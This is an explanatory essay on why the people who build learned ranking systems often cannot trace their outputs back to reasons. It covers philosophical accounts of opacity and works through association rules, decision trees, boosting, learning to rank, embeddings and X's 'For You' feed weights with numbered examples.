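# Opacity in data mining and ranking systems: procedures their own designers cannot follow

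## What does it mean to say that programmers cannot follow a machine's procedure?

In writing about computing, a system is opaque when someone who builds it or receives its output cannot tell how or why it produced that output. Most of the systems in question rank things. Search engines rank web pages, social media feeds rank posts, lenders rank applicants by credit score, and banks rank card payments by how likely they are to be fraudulent. Many of these systems depend on data mining, the automated search of large datasets for patterns that nobody specified in advance. The engineers who build them can follow the procedure in the sense that they can read the code and repeat the arithmetic, but they often cannot follow it in the sense of being able to explain why one item ranks above another.

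### Two posts in a feed

X, the social network that used to be Twitter, shows its users a feed with the name "For You". The feed is a recommender system, meaning a system that selects and orders items for a particular user. X describes the mechanism in the documentation that accompanies its public code. The system collects posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the network, and passes them all to a component with the name Phoenix. For each post, Phoenix estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the post's score, and sorting by score produces the ranking:

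score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a copied link × probability of a copied link) + …

X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. Copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

Suppose that a user opens the feed and finds a stranger's article above a friend's photograph. With made-up probabilities, and leaving aside every signal except likes and copied links, the sums might look like this:

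| Post | Probability of a like (weight 1) | Probability of a copied link (weight 40) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's article | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21 |
| Friend's photograph | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 |

At this level, even someone who isn't an engineer can follow why the article comes first. The system estimates that the user is four times as likely to copy the article's link as the photograph's, and copied links carry a lot of weight. One can also calculate that the photograph would have come first if that weight had been below about 17.

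The difficulty begins when we ask where the 0.004 came from. Phoenix produced it, and no one at X typed it in or wrote a rule that yields it. Machine-learning researchers call Phoenix a model, in the narrow sense of a function that a system has learned from data. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) records this usage. This model is a neural network, a very long chain of simple calculations in which each stage works on the results of the one before.

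A model's inputs are called features, and each is one measured property of an item, a person or a query. In a hand-built ranking system, an engineer might choose the age of a post as one feature and the author's follower count as another. X says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and that Phoenix works from the user's history of likes, replies and shares instead. It made the same claim for an earlier version in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Without hand-engineered features, there is no list of chosen properties to consult for a reason for the 0.004. Neural networks typically use embeddings instead, which are lists of learned numbers that stand for a word, an item or a user. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that the numbers in an embedding may have no clear meaning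 even to experts in the field that the data come from.

The numbers inside the model that do the multiplying are its parameters, and training sets them. In training, a program runs the model on past examples, measures how far its outputs are from what really happened, and nudges every parameter in the direction that makes the error smaller. Then it does this again, a great many times. (Press reports also call X's signal weights "parameters". Those weights sit in a configuration file, outside the neural network, where a person can read them.)

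The claim that programmers cannot follow a machine's procedure is about the trained function. Programmers write a training program, and training produces the function that ranks. The training program is not mysterious. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course on machine learning often have to write its central algorithm themselves.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* separates prediction opacity, which concerns the finished function, from learning opacity, which concerns how training arrived at it. Someone can know the training recipe by heart and still not know why it ended in particular parameter values, because training, like many complex systems in nature, is sensitive to its starting conditions and feeds its results back into itself. This is consistent with the remark about first-year students,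 because understanding the recipe, as they do, is different from understanding what happened in a particular training run.

### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

People sometimes cannot follow a ranking for more mundane reasons, and arguments about opacity go wrong when they confuse these with the interesting one. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems that classify and rank, provides the standard way of separating them and uses a spam filter as one of its worked examples.

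Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state keeps a system's workings to itself, sometimes under the protection of trade-secret law. The second is technical illiteracy, the gap between people who can read code and people who cannot. The third, which can be called "machine-learning opacity", arises from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates. Burrell traces it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and human-scale reasoning.

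The division matters in practice because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) puts Burrell's argument, one has to recognise which form of opacity is present to choose an intervention that could help. Publishing the code removes secrecy, and teaching people to program removes technical illiteracy. Neither removes machine-learning opacity, since a company's own engineers have the code and know how to program, and they still run into it.

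X's releases show what the remedies can and cannot do. The August release contained ten to fifteen times as much code as the previous one, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, and outside specialists in recommender systems reviewed it beforehand. X still keeps secret the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, on the ground that spammers would exploit them. For users who don't read code, X is testing a page that lists any labels on their accounts or posts that could limit their reach. This works around technical illiteracy without removing it. An outside specialist can now explain the weighted sum for the two posts as well as anyone at X can, but cannot explain the 0.004 by reading the code, and there is no reason to think that rereading it would help.

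The boundaries between the forms are less clear in practice. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes people who are competent to understand a machine in principle but cannot actually do so, because the model has too many connections for anyone to examine. They are technically literate, and more of the same skill would help them little. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a post on the philosophy blog digressionsimpressions, criticizes Burrell's article for never defining opacity itself, and adds that the article's machine-learning form of opacity is a variant of an older idea from the philosophy of science.

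### Opaque to whom, and when

That older idea comes from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher at the University of Virginia who was thinking about computer simulations. His *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time.

Under this definition, a procedure is opaque to a particular person at a particular time, so the claim that an algorithm is opaque is incomplete unless it says to whom. On 12 August 2026, the weight of a copied link was opaque to ordinary users of the feed. Two days later, it was no longer opaque to anyone who had looked at the release. It was presumably never opaque to the engineers who maintain the feed.

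Humphreys leaves it fairly open which elements are "epistemically relevant". He gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader considers a step essential to the justification and another finds it too trivial to mention. What is relevant in the feed also depends on the person. A user who wonders why a stranger's article has turned up may be content to learn that the system predicts that the link will be copied, but an engineer who suspects that the estimate is wrong needs to know much more.

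In Humphreys's stronger notion, a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) treats this impossibility as a practical matter that depends on how much time, money and computing power the person has. On that reading, the statement that no human can follow some ranking is about people with today's tools, and new tools could make it false.

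Not everyone accepts that opacity should depend on the knower. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that writers use the word sometimes for a property of a system and sometimes for a person's situation. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that the accounts descending from Humphreys attribute opacity to the limitations of agents, such as a lack of skill, when some opacity has another source. The dispute seems to matter less than it might for rankings, because describing Burrell's mismatch as a fact about neural networks or as a fact about people doesn't change what an engineer at X can find out.

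A more serious difficulty is the word "all" in Humphreys's definition. If ignorance of a single relevant element is enough to make a program opaque, then nearly every large program is opaque to nearly everyone, including plenty of payroll software that contains no machine learning. The definition is good for identifying who lacks knowledge but much less useful for identifying what kind of knowledge they lack.

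### The algorithm, the code and the run

Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* treats transparency as the opposite of opacity. It sets aside secrecy and lack of training, and considers only the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. Such people can know three things about a system.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules the system uses to turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and input data.

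Any of these can be present without the others. Creel mentions cosmologists who computed the same function with two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that their field had not noticed. They had known the algorithm without knowing exactly what the code was doing. With balloon-borne telescopes, the run matters because cosmic rays flip bits in the instruments and corrupt the data, which nobody could discover by studying the program.

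In the case of the two posts, an engineer at X can have structural transparency by reading the code that defines Phoenix's layers. If the company logged the user's history, the posts, and the parameter values at that moment, the engineer can have run transparency too. An outsider would lack the user's history. *Contextual Trust* (2023) suggests that even a copy of the input data provides some run transparency, so a user who obtained their own history would have some.

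Only part of the system lacks functional transparency. *Contextual Trust* argues that source code will sometimes give an acceptable description of the algorithm as well. This is true of the weighted sum, which anyone can read off the code, but not of Phoenix. Phoenix's code specifies how many layers to compute and in what order, and it would be the same if training had produced a model with entirely different outputs. The rules that take this user and this article to 0.004, if "rules" is the right word, exist only as parameter values.

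Philosophers disagree about how much of a neural network can be understood. Creel allows that one can know how a neural network is realised in code, at least if the network is small. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) denies deep networks even this structural transparency, because it is unclear how the parameters implement whatever the network has learned. The disagreement seems to be about whether parameters count as part of the code, and both sides agree that the learned algorithm is hidden.

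### Tracing the steps and having a reason

The engineer could trace the 0.004 anyway, because the log contains the input numbers and the parameters. After doing the multiplications and additions layer by layer, the engineer would arrive at 0.004 and know that the computer made no mistake. But the engineer still wouldn't know whether the estimate depended on the article's subject, its author, the user's late-night habits, or something for which there is no word. People find learned rankings strange mostly because one can trace every arithmetic step of a run and still lack a reason for the result.

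Speed alone does not stop programmers from following a machine's procedure. Humphreys describes computations as too fast and too complex for any human to reproduce, and Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to a language model's output in real time. But Creel replies convincingly that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, and people understand it well by looking at the code and logs afterwards.

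Size is a better explanation, but an incomplete one. Checking a long enough computation by hand would take more than a lifetime, so people cannot follow it in practice even if it is transparent "in principle". Creel argues that a second source of opacity would remain even if hand checking were feasible, because the checker would still not know how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the outcome. With a neural network, an observer could follow every unit's response to an image and still not know why the network classified it correctly.

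Humphreys illustrates the same gap with an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which turbulence or temperature would be very hard to recognise. The tape would describe the molecules completely, but not at the level where these properties appear.

### What would count as following

If a complete trace isn't enough to make a procedure followable, something else must be, or the claim that nobody can follow these systems could never be false. Creel discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The time limit is an improvement, but Creel objects that getting from one input to one output may only show that the person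 was lucky with an easy path. By the argument above, even a hard path might not reveal a reason for the prediction.

A stricter standard can draw on these objections. A person follows the logic of a ranking if, in a reasonable time, that person can:

1. name what made the difference between two items, in terms that the person understands, and say roughly how much each thing contributed;
2. predict, without running the model, how the order would change if one of those things were different;
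3. show that this account matches what the model computed, and does not merely happen to fit its output.

Creel keeps the third condition, which may look pedantic, because a short, sensible list of factors can fit a particular decision well even though the system never used any such list to reach it.

The weighted sum in X's feed easily meets the standard. The table shows the difference, 17 is a prediction about a changed weight, and the sum is the calculation the system performs. An engineer with only the code and a full trace fails the first condition for the 0.004. The standard does not require anyone to memorise parameters or keep pace with the machine, nor does the model have to work as a person would. Someone can also meet the standard partly, by identifying the largest influence on a score but missing the rest.

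An engineer could find out exactly why Phoenix ranked a particular article above a particular photograph and still have no idea how it treats other users or other subjects. "We understand our ranking" can therefore mean that someone has explained a single result or, in a much stronger sense, that someone could explain any result the system might produce.

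## How do data mining and ranking systems produce an order?

The simplest learned rankings come from counting, and anyone can check them by hand. Phoenix, the neural network behind X's feed, is at the other extreme. Between them are several methods that engineers use to rank web pages, products and loan applicants. Each is somewhat harder to read than the one before and meets less of the standard set out above for following a ranking.

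### Counting what goes together

An association rule is a finding that people or records with one property tend to have another. Suppose a social network with ten users keeps a list of the subjects each user has liked posts about.

| User | Subjects liked |
|---|---|
| 1 | cycling, maps |
| 2 | cycling, maps, cooking |
| 3 | cycling, maps |
| 4 | cycling, cooking |
| 5 | maps, cooking |
| 6 | cooking |
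| 7 | cooking |
| 8 | cooking, football |
| 9 | football |
| 10 | cooking, football |

A data-mining program run on this table might report the rule "cycling → maps" with three numbers attached.

- *Support* is the share of all users who like both subjects. Users 1, 2 and 3 do, so the support is 3/10 = 0.30.
- *Confidence* is the share of cycling fans who also like maps. There are four cycling fans and three of them like maps, so the confidence is 3/4 = 0.75.
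- *Lift* is the confidence divided by the share of all users who like maps. Four users in ten do, so the lift is 0.75/0.40, or about 1.9. Cycling fans are nearly twice as likely to like maps as users in general.

Lift is needed because confidence can mislead. The rule "football → cooking" has a seemingly high confidence of 2/3, but seven in ten users like cooking anyway. Its lift is 0.95, so knowing that someone likes football barely helps predict whether they like cooking.

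Rules like these already produce an order. If a new user likes a post about cycling, the network can sort the other subjects by confidence and show maps first (0.75), then cooking (0.50), then football (0).

No one tells the program to look for cycling and maps, so it has to consider every combination of subjects. With 1,000 subjects, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Mining programs narrow the search by using the fact that a pair can't be more common than the rarer of its two members. The program counts single subjects, discards any below a minimum support, and builds pairs only from the rest. It then does the same for triples. A search this wide will also find some rules by chance. In the table, a change in one user's tastes would lower the confidence of "cycling → maps" from 0.75 to 0.50.

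An association rule easily meets the standard for being followable because it consists of only a few counts. Those counts don't show why cycling fans like maps, but a person can follow the whole procedure without knowing that.

### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts cases by testing one feature after another. Suppose the network has shown users 100 posts, 20 of which got a like, and uses this record to predict likes for new posts. The training program measures how well each feature separates the liked posts from the others.

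One common measure is Gini impurity. If a share p of the posts in a group got a like, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p), the chance that two posts drawn at random from the group (putting the first one back) had different outcomes. For all 100 posts it is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The program searches for a split that lowers the average impurity, weighting each resulting group by its size.

| Split | Liked, first group | Liked, second group | Average impurity |
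|---|---|---|---|
| User follows the author, or doesn't | 16 of 40 | 4 of 60 | 0.267 |
| Post has a picture, or doesn't | 11 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 0.319 |

Following the author wins easily. The program then repeats the search inside each group. Among the 40 posts from followed accounts, it might find that users liked 12 of the 20 that were less than six hours old and 4 of the 20 older ones. If it stops there, the tree looks like this:

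- The user doesn't follow the author: score 4/60, or about 0.07.
- The user follows the author, and the post is less than six hours old: score 0.60.
- The user follows the author, and the post is older: score 0.20.

This ranking is easy to read but crude, since every post gets one of only three scores and most posts tie. A deeper tree distinguishes more finely between posts, but each extra level can double the number of end points (called leaves), and a tree with 20 levels can have more than a million. An engineer could still explain any single post's score by reading the 20 tests on its path, but no one could read the whole tree to get an overview of how it ranks posts.

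### Hundreds of small trees

Gradient boosting keeps the trees small and uses hundreds of them. Each new tree predicts the error that all the earlier trees have left, and the program adds a fraction of the new tree's output to the running total:

new prediction = old prediction + step size × output of the new tree

Suppose the aim is to predict how long a user will look at a post. One post in the training data held a user's attention for 10 seconds and another for 2. The program starts by predicting the average, 6 seconds, for both, so the errors are +4 and −4. If the next tree separates the two posts, it outputs +4 for one and −4 for the other. With a step size of 0.1, the predictions move to 6.4 and 5.6. The errors are now 3.6 in each direction, and the program fits the next tree to those. After 20 such trees, the predictions are 9.5 and 2.5, and the errors are down to about half a second.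 The steps are small because any one tree may have fit a chance pattern in the data, and a small step limits the resulting error.

The word "gradient" refers to the general case, where the aim may be something other than predicting a number of seconds. Each tree then predicts which way and how far each score should move to reduce the engineers' chosen measure of error.

A boosted model with 500 trees of 32 leaves each contains 16,000 leaf values, and a post's score is the sum of 500 of them, one from each tree. An engineer can print those 500 numbers and confirm that they add up to the score. But the 300th tree was built only to correct the combined errors of the 299 before it, so its tests make little sense in isolation. The age of the post might appear in 200 trees, raising the score in some and lowering it in others, depending on what else those trees test.

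The features still have names, so an engineer who suspects that age is the problem can change the age, run the model again and see what happens. The engineer knows what to change, but has to run the model to learn the effect.

### Training for order instead of accuracy

In the systems described so far, the model learns to predict likes or seconds, and the order comes from sorting by its predictions. Learning to rank instead trains a model so that the order of its scores matches a desired order, which might come from human graders or from people's past clicks.

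The *pointwise* approach, already described, predicts a value for each item separately and then sorts the items by those values. Its weakness is that predictions can be close to the correct values and still put the items in the wrong order. Suppose that two web pages deserve grades of 3 and 2 for some query. A model that predicts 2.4 and 2.6 puts the pages in the wrong order, but its squared error, the usual measure, is only 0.72. A model that predicts 5 and 4 gets the order right with a squared error of 8. Pointwise training would therefore select the first model.

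*Pairwise* training works on two items at a time. If the model gives items i and j the scores s_i and s_j, training treats the gap between them as a probability that i belongs above j:

P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

If i and j have equal scores, the predicted probability that i belongs above j is 0.5. A lead of 1 for i gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. When i does belong above j, the program nudges s_i up and s_j down, and the size of the nudge is 1 minus this probability. A pair already in the right order by 3 points gets a nudge of 0.05, while a pair in the wrong order by 1 point gets 0.73. Training therefore mostly adjusts the scores of pairs that are out of order or close to it.

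Pairwise training treats all pairs alike, although people mostly look at the top of a list. *Listwise* training evaluates the whole list at once. One method converts each item's score s_i into a probability of coming first, exp(s_i) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the items, and compares these probabilities with those that a perfect set of scores would give.

The usual measure of a whole list's quality is NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each item contributes a gain that grows steeply with its grade, divided by a discount that grows slowly with its position:

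DCG = sum over positions of (2^grade − 1) / log₂(position + 1)

NDCG = DCG of this order / DCG of the best possible order

Suppose four pages have grades from 0 (useless) to 3 (excellent), and a model ranks them in the order 2, 3, 0, 1.

| Position | Grade | Gain | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 1.58 | 4.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.32 | 0.43 |

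The total is 7.85. The best order, 3, 2, 1, 0, would score 9.39, so the NDCG is about 0.84.

Gradient descent can't train a ranking system directly on NDCG because it needs a slope to follow. Most small changes in the scores leave the order unchanged, so NDCG stays the same and its slope is zero. When two items change places, NDCG jumps, and at that point it has no slope.

LambdaMART, a method that combines boosted trees with pairwise training, gets around this by multiplying each pairwise nudge by the amount that NDCG would change if the two items swapped places:

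nudge = |change in NDCG from swapping i and j| × 1 / (1 + exp(s_i − s_j))

In the example, the model puts two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. Swapping positions 1 and 2 would change NDCG by 0.157, and swapping positions 3 and 4 would change it by 0.007. If the score gaps are equal, the program corrects the top pair about 21 times as strongly as the bottom pair. For each page, it adds up the upward corrections, subtracts the downward ones, and trains the next tree to predict the result.

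This makes the model harder to interpret, however many trees it has. A LambdaMART score has no unit. Adding 10 to every page's score for a query wouldn't change the order or any of the nudges, so a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. Each tree's target also depends on where the earlier trees put all the other pages in the list, so it is very difficult to say what any particular leaf value is for.

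An advantage of X's feed is that Phoenix outputs probabilities, so an engineer can compare a predicted 5% chance of a like with how often users like posts given that prediction.

### Embeddings and retrieval

A boosted model is practical for scoring hundreds or thousands of items. A social network has millions of recent posts, and running a large model on all of them each time someone opens the app would be far too slow. Systems of this size first retrieve a few thousand candidates with a method that takes little computation, then rank them with one that takes more.

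The cheap method relies on embeddings. One neural network turns what the system knows about a user into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. Engineers call this arrangement a two-tower model. To compare a user with a post, the system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The result is their dot product. With invented embeddings of three numbers each:

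- User: (0.8, −0.2, 0.5)
- Post P: (0.6, 0.1, 0.4). Dot product: 0.48 − 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.66
- Post Q: (−0.3, 0.9, 0.2). Dot product: −0.24 − 0.18 + 0.10 = −0.32

The system retrieves P but not Q. Training typically adjusts both towers so that the dot product is high for posts a user went on to engage with and low for others. A post's embedding doesn't depend on who is viewing it, so the system saves computation by calculating it once and reusing it for every user.

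The numbers in an embedding have no clear meaning, partly because rotating all the embeddings together changes every number but leaves every dot product the same. The ranking depends only on the positions of users and posts relative to one another, so one usually cannot say what the 0.8 in the user's embedding stands for.

Those relative positions can still carry information that nobody put there on purpose. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions*, trained a recommender on what nearly 40,000 X users had shared. The users' positions inside the model reflected where they stood between left and right, independently of attributes such as age and gender. The researchers could then alter this part of the representation and measure how the recommendations' political leaning, diversity and relevance changed. The model was their own, not X's,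 and the recommendations were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't prove that X's feed represents politics in this way. But it does show that ordinary recommendation training is enough to produce such a representation, and that researchers who know what to look for can sometimes find it, although no single number in the embedding is labelled "politics".

### Inside X's feed

X's "For You" feed combines most of these pieces in one system. X published the code on 20 January 2026 and updated it on 15 May. Antipov notes that the August release includes the code X uses to train and run Phoenix in production, whereas earlier releases mostly contained a demonstration version.

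When a user opens the feed, the system fetches the user's recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It then collects candidate posts. According to the documentation that X (2026) published with the May update, a component with the name Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from followed accounts. Phoenix supplies posts from everyone else by means of a two-tower model and dot products. Between them, the sources produce a few thousand candidates per request, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code. (Its writer read the code with the help of an AI system, so the finer details deserve some caution. The main weights agree with the ones that Antipov reports.)

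Filters then remove duplicates, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, posts containing muted words, subscriber-only posts the user hasn't paid for, and posts that are too old. Antipov gives the age limit as 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found different limits for different sources of posts and describes a single figure as too broad.

The remaining candidates go to the second part of Phoenix, a transformer. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items and uses an operation called attention to let the numbers that represent one item depend on those that represent others. X adapted the design from Grok-1, a language model by Elon Musk's company xAI. In Phoenix, the sequence consists of things the user has recently engaged with, followed by the candidates. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered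 Algorithm Code*, which describes the January version, this history covers the last 128 posts. The model also keeps a lasting embedding for each user, so it doesn't rely only on recent activity.

The candidate posts can't attend to one another, only to the user's history, so Phoenix gives a post the same probabilities whichever other posts are in the batch. X's stated reasons for this include consistency and being able to store and reuse the results. In the August code, a user who refreshes within three minutes may get a feed built from stored scores rather than a new run of the model.

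For each candidate, Phoenix then outputs a set of predictions. The May documentation lists 15:

- eleven that X treats as favourable: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking on the post, clicking on the author's profile, watching a video, expanding a photo, sharing, lingering, and following the author;
- four that it treats as unfavourable: marking the post "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author, and reporting the post.

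Other counts differ. skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* finds 18 actions in the scoring code, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about 60 separate predictions in the August version. Some of these are amounts rather than probabilities, such as the number of seconds a user will spend on a post.

X has published the design of this model but not all of its contents. The May release included a small, trained, two-layer version of Phoenix, and outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system themselves before the August release, as ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported. The parameters of the Phoenix that ranks the real feed are still private, according to *What's missing*, an unsigned guide to the release.

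### The weighted sum

The earlier example of the article and the photograph set the weight of a like to 1 for convenience. In the August configuration it was 0.5, and the other weights looked like this:

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in another way | 2 |
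| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of people who have already done so. X added a note to the code on 14 August to clarify this. Many people had concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, since 234 is 468 times 0.5. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would have no effect on the score. A weight therefore reflects both how rare an action is and how much X cares about it.

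An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose that a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50, and that Phoenix makes the following predictions for two posts:

| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = **0.15** | 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.05 = **0.09** |
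| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.05 + 0.20 − 0.05 = **0.20** | 0.05 + 0.08 − 0.05 = **0.08** |

With a reply weight of 10, B ranks first. If someone at the company lowers that weight below 5 in a configuration file, A ranks first, even though the model and its predictions have not changed. Anyone can calculate from the table that A and B tie at a weight of 5.

The two feeds differ because people at the company changed how much it values replies compared with likes, a decision they could defend or reverse. The system's estimate of what this user wants stayed the same, though a person who saw only the feeds might well conclude that it had changed.

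X uses more than one reply weight. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a bonus of 15 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other, which raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. If A in the invented example came from such an account and its reply weight also rose fourfold, from 10 to 40, its score would rise to 0.45 and it would overtake B by a wide margin. The bonus adds little to the score of a friend's post that the viewer is unlikely to reply to.

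### After the sum

In the August code, several adjustments follow the weighted sum.

If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, the system compresses the post's score into a narrow range just above zero. These posts keep their order relative to one another but rank below all others.

A second adjustment helps new posts from small accounts. If the author has fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people have seen the post, the system may lift it to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. It does this for one post at a time.

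The system also reduces the scores of posts when the same author appears repeatedly. The author's highest-ranked post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% of its own score, the third about 44%, and later posts approach a minimum of 25%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of posts by the same author that rank higher.

All posts then lose a quarter of their score, except original posts (not replies or reposts) from accounts the user follows.

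X's multipliers can make posts A and B change places again. At the original reply weight, B leads by 0.20 to 0.15. If B's author already has one post higher up, B drops to 0.125 and A comes first. If instead B comes from a stranger and A from a friend, B's score falls to 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, which ties with A. The stranger's article in the earlier example would still rank above the friend's photograph after the same reduction, because 0.21 × 0.75 is about 0.16 and the photograph had 0.14.

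Finally, the system chooses 50 posts from roughly the top 150, balancing high scores against similarity so that the feed doesn't fill with near-identical posts. It shows only 35 of the 50, because a last check for things like spam and violence will remove some. Inserting adverts can change the order again, since X moves ordinary posts so that adverts appear only next to suitable ones.

Phoenix scores each post independently, but several of these later steps depend heavily on what else is in the feed. A post may be in ninth place because the same author had a higher-scoring one in second. A person can find this reason in the code for those steps, but not by studying Phoenix.

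### What X removed and what it kept

The adjustments just described make it hard to accept X's claim that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and "most heuristics", a phrase added in the May documentation.

Read narrowly, the claim may well be true. If a feature is an input to the model, Phoenix, then X relies mainly on the user's record of engagement. The documentation also mentions "user features", such as the list of followed accounts, but that list is raw data, not something an engineer devised. The same document later makes the more modest claim that there is no manual feature engineering "for content relevance".

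However, the claim is false as a description of the whole ranking. A post's final position depends on its age, whether it is an original or a reply, whether the viewer follows the author, whether the author follows back, how many people have seen it, how many followers its author has, and how many posts by the same author rank above it. Engineers chose each of these properties and decided how the system should use it. These properties are hand-engineered features, except that they act on the score from outside the neural network. The claim covers only "most heuristics", but there are many exceptions, including a filter that removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian election law in 2026. A comment above the code quotes the relevant statute.

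X's claim is clearer in comparison with its previous system, an earlier version of whose code Twitter published in 2023. *X just open sourced its algorithm* describes that system as having hundreds of hand-engineered features and the new one as "one transformer model and a handful of pipes around it". Removing the features was a real change, but this description of the new system seems too simple given the August release, where Antipov finds SimClusters working alongside Phoenix to find posts from outside the user's network. SimClusters detects communities of users, and X lists it as part of the older system.

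The newer system also still uses a weighted sum. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* describes a formula in the 2023 code that likewise gave a high weight to the predicted probability of negative feedback. The largest change between the two systems is therefore the source of the probabilities. In 2023, an engineer who doubted a prediction could at least go through a list of named inputs like those in the boosted trees above, whereas with Phoenix the engineer has a history of engagement and a great many parameters to examine.

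Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) says that Facebook's ranking infers people's interests from what they like, comment on and watch, "among thousands of other signals". Facebook has also begun to let users type what they want to see more or less of, and a language model uses the text in ranking. The announcement is written for users and doesn't explain how a typed request changes a score, so readers can't tell whether the request acts as a readable rule, like a muted word on X, or as another input to a learned function.

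X's system has also changed since August. In October 2026 Musk described a new ranking model that predicts viewing time more accurately and a new retrieval model that is meant to retrieve posts people will read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X hasn't said how much influence the new models have, and that it is unclear whether all users have them yet.

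The weights also change between releases. Mick, an X user, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the successive releases, that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in a release after 24 November, and that the action now "costs more". No one else appears to have confirmed these numbers. If they are right, the weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty for "not interested" fell relative to a like. A predicted "not interested" weighed as much as 86 predicted likes in August and 79 in the later release.

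## Why can the designers not trace a result back to reasons?

A weighted sum is among the easiest kinds of ranking to read, as X's published weights show, but even a weighted sum may not give a reason for its result. The spam filter in Burrell's *How the machine thinks* is an example. It records only which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in an email, ignoring their order. Training gives each word a weight. To judge an email, the filter adds up the weights of its words and compares the total with a threshold.

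Burrell's example is a "Nigerian 419" scam, in which a stranger promises the reader a share of a fortune in return for help. A person asked why the email is spam will describe the trick, but nothing in the filter corresponds to it. The words with the heaviest weights towards spam include "our", "click" and "remove", which honest people use all the time. They have these weights because they were more common in the spam the filter trained on than in the other emails. If a scammer wrote "my" instead of "our", the email's spam score would fall, although the scam would be the same.

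By the standard set out earlier, an engineer can follow this filter. The engineer can read how much each word contributes and see the effect of changing one, but this information doesn't amount to a reason for calling the email a fraud. The filter is also an easy case, because every input has a name, every word has one fixed effect, and no other model is involved. Six complications make most ranking systems harder to trace.

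### Features that change each other's effects

In a weighted sum, a feature adds the same amount to every score. In a decision tree or a neural network, the amount can depend on the other features, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose a model predicts how many seconds a user will look at a post:

| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 | 6 |
| Video | 2 | 10 |

Video and text do equally well when averaged over the day, even though the format affects how every post does. An engineer who looked only at the average would miss this effect.

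How to divide one score among its features is also unclear. Suppose a video in the evening scores 10 seconds and a text in the morning scores 6. Changing the text to a video first loses 4 seconds, and moving it to the evening then gains 8. Moving the text to the evening first has no effect, and changing it to a video then gains 4. So the video contributed either −4 or +4 seconds, depending on which change we count first. Attribution methods, which divide scores in this way, have to settle such cases by convention.

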